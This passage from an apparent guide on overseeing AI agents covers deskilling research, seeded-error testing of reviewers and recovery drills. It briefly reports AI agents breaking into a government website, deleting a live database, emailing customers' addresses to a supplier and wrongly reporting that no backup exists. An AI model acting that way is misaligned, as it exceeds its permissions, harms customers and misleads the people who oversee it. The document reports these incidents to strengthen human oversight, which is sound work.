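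OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI also added monitoring that raises an alarm during tests, and told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports. That quick notification is only one case, and it came while the company was under close scrutiny. OpenAI had been free to decide whether to notify, but the Australian government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make such reports compulsory, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

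If the online shop has customers in the EU, the GDPR requires it to report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 33 allows the shop to supply the details in stages, so the engineer can report that the agent emailed customers' addresses to the supplier before finding out why. A useful first message to the customers would state what the shop knows, what it is still checking, what they should do and when they will hear more.

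### Preparing before the agent fails

Most of what the engineer needs at three in the morning has to exist already. The backups should belong to an account that the agent cannot use, or at least one in which it can add copies but not change or delete them. They also have to go back to before the damage. If the shop keeps daily copies for 30 days and notices the damage after 72, as in Philadelphia, every copy will contain it. If the shop kept one copy a month for a year, the engineer could recover the damaged records from a clean copy.

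After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation should keep a similar mistake from affecting live data, and the better rollback should help repair the damage if one does.

Staged changes limit how much there is to repair. Suppose the payment service runs on ten servers, and each handles a tenth of the payments and reconciles them at night. The shop could apply the new settings to one server and wait until the next day to update the others. The crash would then interrupt about 10% of payments. But the pause between stages has to be long enough for the fault to appear. If the shop updated one server at five in the afternoon and the rest at seven, all ten would be broken by three in the morning.

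A manual fallback keeps the business going while the agent is off. At the shop, this could be a written procedure for accepting orders at night and charging for them in the morning. The engineer must be able to read it when the shop's servers are down, so the shop should keep a copy on paper or with an outside service. The shop also needs people who can still carry out the procedure after the agent has done the routine work for a year or two.

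The shop needs a recovery drill to find out whether these preparations work together. It can break a copy of its servers without warning, ask whoever is on duty to go through all seven steps, and time each one to find the longest delay. The drill should include some of the obstacles from the real cases, such as an agent reporting that no backup exists when there is one, or an affected supplier whose only published address is a shared inbox that someone reads once a day. If the drill shows that only a colleague on holiday can open the backups, the shop can give someone else access the same afternoon.

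## Keeping and building the skill to check

A recovery drill works only if somebody on the team can still trace a fault and restore a service without the agent. An engineer who repaired servers by hand for ten years may lose that skill once the agent does the routine work, a loss researchers call deskilling. A junior engineer who joins after the team adopts the agent may never learn the skill.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

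In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others, so the doctors still did many procedures without it.

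The researchers compared 1,443 procedures done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

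Other things changed that winter too, which makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, counting those done with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would also happen if their earlier results had been partly luck. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

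One of the study's own results suggests that the patients may have changed. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. Yet a review of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors working without AI had already become worse. The second group of patients may instead have had fewer adenomas to find.

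Results from clinics that did not adopt the software would help separate these explanations. If detection at those clinics had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, other causes would account for about four of the six points, leaving only about two that could be due to the software.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

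| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results before and after AI differed by more than chance could explain. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

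Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor used to having help may search less carefully without it, but recover the habit once the software is permanently removed. If so, the Polish result reflects a temporary lapse more than a lost skill. Even a temporary lapse would be a problem at the online shop, where the engineer uses the agent every day until the night it fails.

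### Pilots and accountants

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation taken away. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic controls off.

The pilots had largely kept their hand-flying skills. During arrival at the airport, they strayed from the assigned speed 7 times out of 48 when flying by hand and 4 times out of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

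The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the aircraft's position. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

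The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not go on to find out what. When the altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, as on Air France Flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. An engineer in the same position would notice that the shop's payment figures looked odd but might not know which log to compare them with.

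Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they cannot show how much skill each had lost. But their results match the pattern in an older study they describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots' hand skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that office workers and their managers may not notice the loss either. They studied an accounting firm whose staff had forgotten how to do routine tasks after relying on software for them for years. This is a single case study, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

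### Engineers who learn with AI

Experiments give clearer evidence about newcomers because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant and the others did not. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

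Anthropic, which published the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes, only about two minutes faster than the other group. Because so few people took part, the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true gap between four and 30 percentage points.

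Developers in the group without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand the library. Fixing an error forces a person to work out what the code is doing, so an assistant that prevents the error also removes a chance to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the lowest scores were among developers who delegated the work to the AI. However, the developers chose how to use it, and weaker ones may have been more inclined to delegate.

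Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) likewise said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because AI answers such questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design.

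### Working without AI after using it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people solved 12 problems with fractions, and some of them had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used it solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for the rest, and skipped more of them.

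Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

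How people used the assistant seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without the assistant, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had it. The groups had done equally well beforehand, but people chose what to ask. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, and some participants may just have been annoyed to lose the assistant, especially since their pay did not depend on their answers.

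Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found weaker effects with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. In the middle of the experiment, some could give up a small number of points, and others a larger number, to learn where one object belonged. Everyone then worked alone again. All three groups got faster. The group offered help for fewer points sped up least, but this difference could be due to chance. The groups did not differ in final accuracy.

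The share of time people spent thinking before asking for help predicted how much they improved, though this is only an association. The number of times they asked did not predict improvement. Wu and colleagues also found that people did better with help than they later did alone, so a manager cannot judge an engineer's own skill from work done with an agent.

Some experiments find little or no loss of skill after people use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises one by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which people made a series of decisions with AI help and did no worse afterwards without it, though they had not learned anything extra either. It also describes a study in which secondary-school students with unrestricted AI did worse in mathematics once they lost it, but a version designed to support their learning avoided most of the harm. The evidence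 over longer periods is less certain. A 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese students estimates that those who adopted AI got higher homework marks and lower marks in closed-book exams, but the students were not randomly assigned to use it.

### Checking compared with doing

Most of these studies measure whether people can do a task alone. An approver has to judge someone else's work, which may need different skills. For example, a person who can solve fraction problems correctly may still miss a mistake in a page of someone else's arithmetic.

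In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age and sex. The study can't show how attitude compares with expertise, because the task was meant for people without specialist knowledge.

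Scepticism helped partly because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to answer "incorrect". Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. If only two requests in a thousand were dangerous, the same inclination would mostly produce needless refusals.

Knowledge clearly mattered for some of the errors. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers but only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what to count. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more direct test of expertise, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all of them rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated only 46% correctly. This fits Dissanayake and colleagues' finding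 that better programmers resolved more silent defects.

| Study | What people had to do | Checking or doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Pedersen and colleagues | Find growths without AI | Doing |
| Casner and colleagues | Fly, navigate and diagnose false readings | Doing, with some checking of instruments |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answer questions about code, including its errors | Partly checking |
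| Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | Solve problems alone | Doing |
| Beck and colleagues | Accept or reject an AI's figures | Checking, but not how the skill changes over time |

None of the studies in the table measures whether months of supervising an agent make engineers worse at checking it, which is what the shop most needs to know. The closest evidence Trattner describes is a four-week study in which people judged whether claims were true. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group that went without AI for the whole period.

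Trattner proposes a better test. Researchers would randomly assign people to practise checking with or without AI, wait, and then give everyone new claims to check alone. They would also measure how much people's results drop as soon as the AI is unavailable. Suppose engineers who practised with an agent catch 90% of faults with its help and 60% without it. The 30-point drop measures how much the agent helps, but not whether the engineers have lost skill. If engineers who practised alone also catch 60%, the two groups are equally good at checking alone, but if they catch 75%, the engineers who practised with the agent are 15 points worse.

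### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and hold that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People keep their critical judgement by looking for evidence and weighing explanations, and they have fewer chances to do this once an agent does the work. Newcomers may never develop that judgement.

The least certain step is applying findings about people who use AI to people who oversee it. Much of the evidence concerns people who let AI do a task for them, and overseeing can involve more thought. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors when they had to manage without the flight computer. Following the automation closely may help pilots keep their skills, or less able pilots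 may find it harder to concentrate.

If attention protects skill, someone who answers a stream of permission prompts is most at risk of losing it. An engineer who predicts where finished work might fail, and designs a test to find out, still practises diagnosis.

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections, the first being that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt. Besides the contrast with search engines, they reply that agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. They add that some improvements bring new faults, and cite research in which training models to reason better also made them invent or misuse tools more often. They also cite brain recordings from people who wrote essays with AI, but Liu and colleagues list that study among those with small samples. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since its doctors showed no clear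 loss after they stopped using AI.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But an explanation helps only a person who can judge it, and no display can relieve the fatigue of approving requests all day. The studies of clearer displays support this, since participants became faster but did not catch more wrong answers.

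The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents yet, and that training on people's approval cannot produce them if the people approving have stopped paying attention. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 support the first point. If agents did become that reliable, a company could let its staff lose the skill to check them, but it would need evidence of the agents' reliability that didn't depend on the judgement of people who had already lost that skill.

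The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that it takes a skill away from experts. The concern is therefore greatest over 10 or 20 years, as engineers who learned by hand retire and are replaced by engineers who didn't.

### Remedies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend are proposals, although other research is relevant to some of them.

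| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Indirect and mixed |
| Attempting the task before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments on over-reliance and on learning, but not on keeping an expert's skill |
| Simulators | Earlier research on pilot training, with one discouraging result |
| Rotation between work with and without AI | A proposal, with indirect evidence from colonoscopy |
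| Apprenticeship | Interviews that show what AI has displaced |

Regular work without AI may not be enough on its own to preserve skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did 648 of 1,382 procedures (47%) without the software after it arrived. If their skill really declined, that much unaided work did not prevent the decline. One reason may be that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually does not find out. In the puzzle experiment, people saw the solution after every problem, and those who never used AI nearly doubled their speed. People who practice without AI should probably see the right answer afterward.

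An engineer can attempt a task first by, for example, writing down the likely cause of a fault before opening the agent's diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which steps like this reduced over-reliance on AI, and they warn that people may dislike them. The results for students with a supportive tutor and for people who asked only for hints suggest that attempting a task first helps learners too. It also adds little work, because the engineer has to think about the fault anyway.

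Casner and colleagues recommend simulators for practising skills such as navigation and diagnosis, citing earlier research that supports their use. But seven of their 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, and these pilots handled the failures in the study no better than the others. The researchers suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. An engineer who restores the same broken database every quarter may likewise learn only how to restore that database.

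Rotation would have people do the same work sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. If Pedersen and colleagues are right about why the two colonoscopy studies differ, a long period without AI may restore careful habits better than switching every few days. Neither study was designed to test this.

Apprenticeship matters most for people new to the work. Juniors still ask senior colleagues about business rules and design, which is useful preparation for reviewing. But they now take many of their small coding questions to AI, so seniors have fewer chances to notice that a junior has misunderstood something larger. A team could replace those chances by having juniors explain their own diagnosis of a fault to a senior every week.

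Training people to be sceptical of AI is a weaker option. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in an AI's suggestions still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped a little.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues are probably right that engineers can let some manual skills go. An engineer can look up a forgotten command in seconds, but relearning how to work out which of five services caused a failure takes longer. The pilots' results suggest that people also lose this kind of skill sooner.

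### A practice schedule for the server team

Suppose the online shop has four experienced engineers and two juniors. They can do most of their practice on faults that the agent has already repaired, recreated on a copy of the servers so that no customer has to wait.

| When | Who | Exercise | Time for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the agent diagnoses a serious fault | Engineer on duty | Write down the likely cause before reading the agent's diagnosis | 3 minutes |
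| Every week | Everyone | Trace one old fault without the agent, then compare the answer with the known cause | 1 hour |
| Every four weeks | Everyone | Diagnose an unfamiliar fault, sometimes with a misleading gauge or log | 2 hours |
| One week in every 12 | Each engineer in turn | Run a low-risk service, such as internal sales reports, with the agent off | About 10 extra hours |
| Every week | Juniors | Repair faults by hand, using AI only for hints, and explain one diagnosis to a senior | 4 hours |

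If the shop has 12 common types of fault, an engineer who traces a different one each week will practise them all in 12 weeks. That is less than the four months after which the pilots in the older study had become significantly worse. Skill at tracing server faults may fade at a different rate from flying skill, so the interval is only a starting point. A shared list of when each engineer last traced each type of fault would show what to practise next.

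Over 12 weeks, an engineer works about 480 hours. The weekly faults take 12 hours, the unfamiliar ones take six, and the unaided week takes ten. If each engineer also writes down 40 predictions, that adds two hours, for a total of 30 hours per engineer. The juniors spend another 48 hours each on manual repairs. The seniors spend an hour a week with each junior, or 24 hours in total. The whole team spends 300 of its 2,880 hours on practice, a little over 10%.

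That is a lot for a small shop. It could first drop the unaided week, which has little evidence behind it, and bring the total down to about 8%. It should be slower to cut the juniors' manual repairs, even though they take the most time, because the strongest evidence is that people learn less when AI does the work.

The juniors could begin with the settings that crashed the payment service at three in the morning. A senior would load those settings onto the copied servers, start the reconciliation and leave the two of them to work out why the service runs out of memory. Afterwards the juniors could read the agent's original explanation for the settings and look for where it went wrong.

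## Testing whether the checking works

The online shop's engineers spend a tenth of their time on scheduled practice, but this doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous request during ordinary work. To find out, the shop has to give them cases whose answers it already knows.

### Numbers that mislead

The approval rate and the number of reviews, which the approval software already records, are poor substitutes for the catch rate. Two engineers who both approve 97% of requests can have catch rates of 100% and zero. The number of reviews is worse, because it goes up when people stop reading. Asking engineers how sure they are also reveals little, since the programmers who missed silent defects were almost as confident as those who resolved them.

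A low refusal rate can mean that reviewers are missing dangerous requests, even though it looks like a sign of a good agent. Suppose the shop sends its engineers only irreversible actions, so they review 64 requests a day, or 1,280 in a month of 20 working days, and they refuse six, all dangerous. If the agents made six dangerous requests that month, the engineers caught every one, but if the agents made 40, the engineers approved 34 of them. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases.

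### Fake threats in airport baggage

Most airport screeners never see a real bomb, so airports can't tell from their ordinary work whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

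Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared these scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Their records from one European airport covered about 1.2 million fake threats, 728 screeners and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes. A catch rate on planted errors is useful for comparing people or periods, but it probably overstates the share of real errors that people catch.

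Whether fakes make people better at finding real threats is less clear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar shapes, and mixed in extra pictures that always contained a target. In one experiment, the extra pictures raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, students looked for two letters but the extra pictures contained only one of them, and the students got no better at finding the other.

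Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with simulated tumours. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read the images mixed with many extra ones that contained targets. The extra images raised both detections and false alarms, which suggests that people became readier to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. The study had only 14 first readers and compared single readers with pairs, so it doesn't show that planted targets are useless.

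These experiments also planted targets at a far higher rate than a company could. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, targets made up a quarter of the pictures. If two in every 1,000 real requests are dangerous, the shop would have to plant about 330 dangerous requests for every 1,000 real ones to match that. Airports add fakes to 1% to 4% of bags. At rates that low, the shop should use planted errors to measure how well its approvers check, and shouldn't rely on them to improve the checking.

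### Planting errors at the shop

A seeded error is a known fault placed among real cases to see whether reviewers notice it. The shop should base its seeded errors on its own incidents and near misses. One could be a request to delete a volume that is described as test data but contains customers' orders. The agent should write the explanation for the request, so that it reads like the agent's other explanations. An engineer who isn't being tested should then confirm that a careful reviewer could find the fault from the information given to reviewers.

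Each seeded error needs a matching safe case, such as a similar request for a volume that really does hold test data. False alarms can then be measured by counting how often reviewers reject the safe cases. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because their airport's software counted every bag that screeners rejected, including those with too much liquid.

The approval button on a seeded request must not be able to run the action. For finished work, the release software should replace the faulty version with the original before anything goes live, and block the release if the replacement fails. Somebody on duty must also know which requests are seeded, or an engineer who spots one could shut down the shop because of a fake problem.

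As soon as the engineer decides on a request, the software should reveal whether the request was real or fake. If it was real, the software should also display an instruction to investigate. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no fake.

The shop could add two seeded errors and two twins a day to its 64 requests. Seeded errors would then make up about 3% of what people reviewed, close to the 2.9% at the airport. At ten minutes each, the four extra requests would take 40 minutes. The shop should spread them at random over people and hours, including the end of a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload caught fewer fakes after only ten minutes.

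### How much 60 seeded errors can show

At two a day, the shop has results from 60 seeded errors after six weeks. Suppose the engineers caught nine, or 15%. The true catch rate could be higher or lower, because another 60 errors would have given a somewhat different count. For an observed share *p* in *n* tests, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

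With *z* = 1.96, which gives a 95% interval, the range for nine catches in 60 is about 8% to 26%.

| Catches | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 9 of 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| 36 of 240 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

Sixty tests are enough to show that something is badly wrong with the checking, since even 26% would be a poor catch rate, but too few to show whether a new display has raised the rate from 15% to 20%. The formula also treats the tests as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if most of the seeded errors are similar or go to one engineer.

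A perfect score can mislead too. An engineer who misses one error in ten would still catch all 30 errors in a test about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ is 0.042. As a rule of thumb, no misses in *n* tests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3/*n*, which is 10% when *n* is 30.

Results for individual engineers are much less reliable. If six engineers share the 60 errors, each gets ten. Even if all six had a true catch rate of 15%, chance would typically leave about one with no catches and another with three or more.

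Buser and colleagues measured this problem as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Early in their study, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With ten errors instead of 93, *k* is about 0.11 and the reliability is about 0.2. If engineers differ as much as the screeners did, about four fifths of the variation in their scores would be due to chance. Giving each engineer 100 seeded errors would take the shop more than a year. Buser and colleagues also found that the number of fakes needed had doubled to 189 by the end of their study, probably because most screeners by then caught nearly all of them. The shop should therefore replace seeded errors that every engineer catches.

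The shop has to read catches and false alarms together. Suppose the catch rate rises from 60% to 75% after a training course, while refusals of the safe twins rise from 5% to 11%. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity is about 1.9 before and after the course, so the engineers have become more likely to refuse requests but no better at telling dangerous ones from safe ones. That may still be worthwhile, but it would mean about seven needless refusals a day instead of three.

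### Testing skill, information, authority and recovery

When an engineer approves work containing a seeded error, the shop can't tell why from the result alone. The engineer may not have understood the request, may have lacked a fact, or may have seen the danger and approved the work anyway because the release was due. The shop needs a separate test for each possibility, and another for recovery.

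Skill is the easiest to test. The engineer traces a fault without the agent, as in the weekly practice, but the fault should be one they have not practised on.

To test whether the engineer on duty has the information needed to check the agent, a colleague interrupts at a random moment and asks what the agent is doing, what it last changed and what it will do next. The colleague then checks the answers against the log. If the engineer got the last change wrong because it wasn't on the screen, the organization should fix the screen. If it was there and the engineer misread it, training is more likely to help.

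Testing whether the engineer has the authority to block a release requires a trial refusal. The engineer and a manager outside the release team choose a real release that can wait a day, because the test depends on an actual delay. The engineer then holds it for an extra check, without the release team knowing that this is a test. The manager records whether the release stays blocked, who presses the engineer to change their mind, and whether the team's target is lowered as the rules require.

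The trial doesn't measure whether an engineer would refuse without a manager's backing, because the engineer and manager agreed on the refusal beforehand. To test that, the shop can plant some errors shortly before a deadline and compare the share caught with the share caught on quiet mornings.

Unannounced drills already test recovery. They are too rare for their successes to prove much, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. They are mainly useful for finding specific obstacles to recovery.

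Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight among the field's open problems, partly because legal requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria. These four tests are a practical attempt at such an evaluation, but nobody has shown that companies that pass them suffer less harm.

### Testing whether help leaves any skill behind

The tests so far measure how well people check now. Trattner proposes a test of whether practising with AI changes how well people later judge, on their own, whether claims are true. In the full protocol, researchers would give people a baseline test and then randomly assign them to one of four groups.

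| Group | What people do during practice |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge the claim |
| Evidence first | See evidence and make a judgement, then see the AI's verdict |
| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

The Tool-Removal Cost is the difference in accuracy with and without the AI's help, which researchers randomly give or withhold right after practice. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference between two groups when everybody checks new claims alone a week or two later.

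In Trattner's invented example, AI adds 20 points to people's accuracy while they can use it. On a later test without it, people score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone and 60% if they had no practice. The transfer effect of practising with AI is therefore ten points compared with no practice, so people have learned something, but zero compared with practising alone. Trattner calls the zero effect "verification on loan" because the extra accuracy disappears with the tool.

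A real study that assigned each of 552 American adults to one of the first three groups shows how easily such a test can go wrong. After about eight days, 474 of them came back. In the answer-first group, accuracy was 88.6% with the AI and 69.2% without it. But everyone had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness could explain some of the drop. The later comparison between the answer-first and evidence-first groups was inconclusive.

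The protocol is a proposal for fact-checking, and nobody has validated it for people who approve agents' actions. Six engineers are too few to fill four groups, so a proper trial would need a large company or several smaller ones. The shop can still borrow from the protocol by tossing a coin for each test fault to decide whether an engineer gets the agent's diagnosis. It can also give half the team one set of faults in spring and another in autumn, and give the other half the same sets in reverse order, so that an easier set isn't mistaken for an improvement in skill.

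### Warning signs between tests

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for changes in how people review an agent's work. Review time may drop while the approval rate stays constant, or fail to rise as the work becomes more complex. People may disagree with the agent less often as they tire. They may also stop asking for more information when the stakes go up. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this last sign themselves but do not test it.

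All of these signs have innocent explanations. Reviews get faster when engineers gain experience or requests become clearer, and refusals fall when the agent improves. A stronger sign is that an engineer spends 40 seconds on every request, whether it deletes old logs or pays a new supplier, though the engineer may have examined the supplier earlier in the day.

Seeded errors can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose refusals drop from 64 to 26 a month. If the team still catches about 24 of each month's 40 seeded errors, the agent has probably improved. If the team now catches only 12, the engineers have probably become less careful. The shop can therefore use trends in review time and refusals to decide when to test, but it should not discipline anyone because of them.

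### Objections to testing reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on fake threats. Being watched may improve work a little. Becker and colleagues cite *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, in which filming people raised detection overall, but they still tended to miss rare targets.

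The shop should tell engineers that it plants errors and what it records, but not when the errors will come. Managers need only the team's results. Each engineer can see their own results and discuss them with a colleague who has no say over their pay. Ten seeded errors each are too few to rank the engineers fairly, but a very low score can still justify a private conversation. If the team catches 60% of the errors, a typical engineer would catch two or fewer out of ten only about once in 80 tries.

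Another objection is that staff learn to recognise the fakes. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners examined 600 fake-threat images and judged 34% of them flawed or unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. But the effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that screeners more easily caught fakes that lined up badly with the rest of the bag. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

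A planted request could be recognizable by an odd server name or a missing ticket number. To check, the shop can show a colleague the layout, sender and time of 20 requests, without the details of the action, and ask which are planted. Someone guessing at random would get about ten right. If the colleague gets 15 or more right, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, the shop should redesign the planted requests.

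Targets are the most serious problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. An engineer who gets a bonus for catching seeded errors could earn it by rejecting more work, whether or not it has errors. A second target for false alarms would prevent that, but would encourage people to look for seeded errors instead of real dangers. The shop can avoid both problems by using the results to change the work, without tying pay to them.

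### A one-page test plan

| When | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Two seeded errors and two safe twins, at random times | Catches, needless refusals, and how many requests the person had already answered |
| Every week | Three questions to the engineer on duty about what the agent is doing | Whether each answer was right, and whether the screen showed it |
| Every 12 weeks | Four unfamiliar faults for each engineer, with a coin toss for the agent's help | Accuracy with and without the agent |
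| Twice a year | A trial refusal | Whether it held, and what happened to the target |
| Four times a year, at least once at night | An unannounced recovery drill | Minutes for each step |

The shop should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. Suppose losses would average $100,000 a year if its engineers approved every dangerous request that reached them, and the shop can accept losses of $30,000. The engineers then have to prevent 70% of the harm. Because reviewers tend to do better on planted errors than on real ones, the lower end of the confidence interval for their catch rate should be at least 70%, which requires them to catch at least 49 of 60 planted errors.

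| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The catch rate is good early in the day and falls after many requests | Too much to read | More staff or fewer agents |
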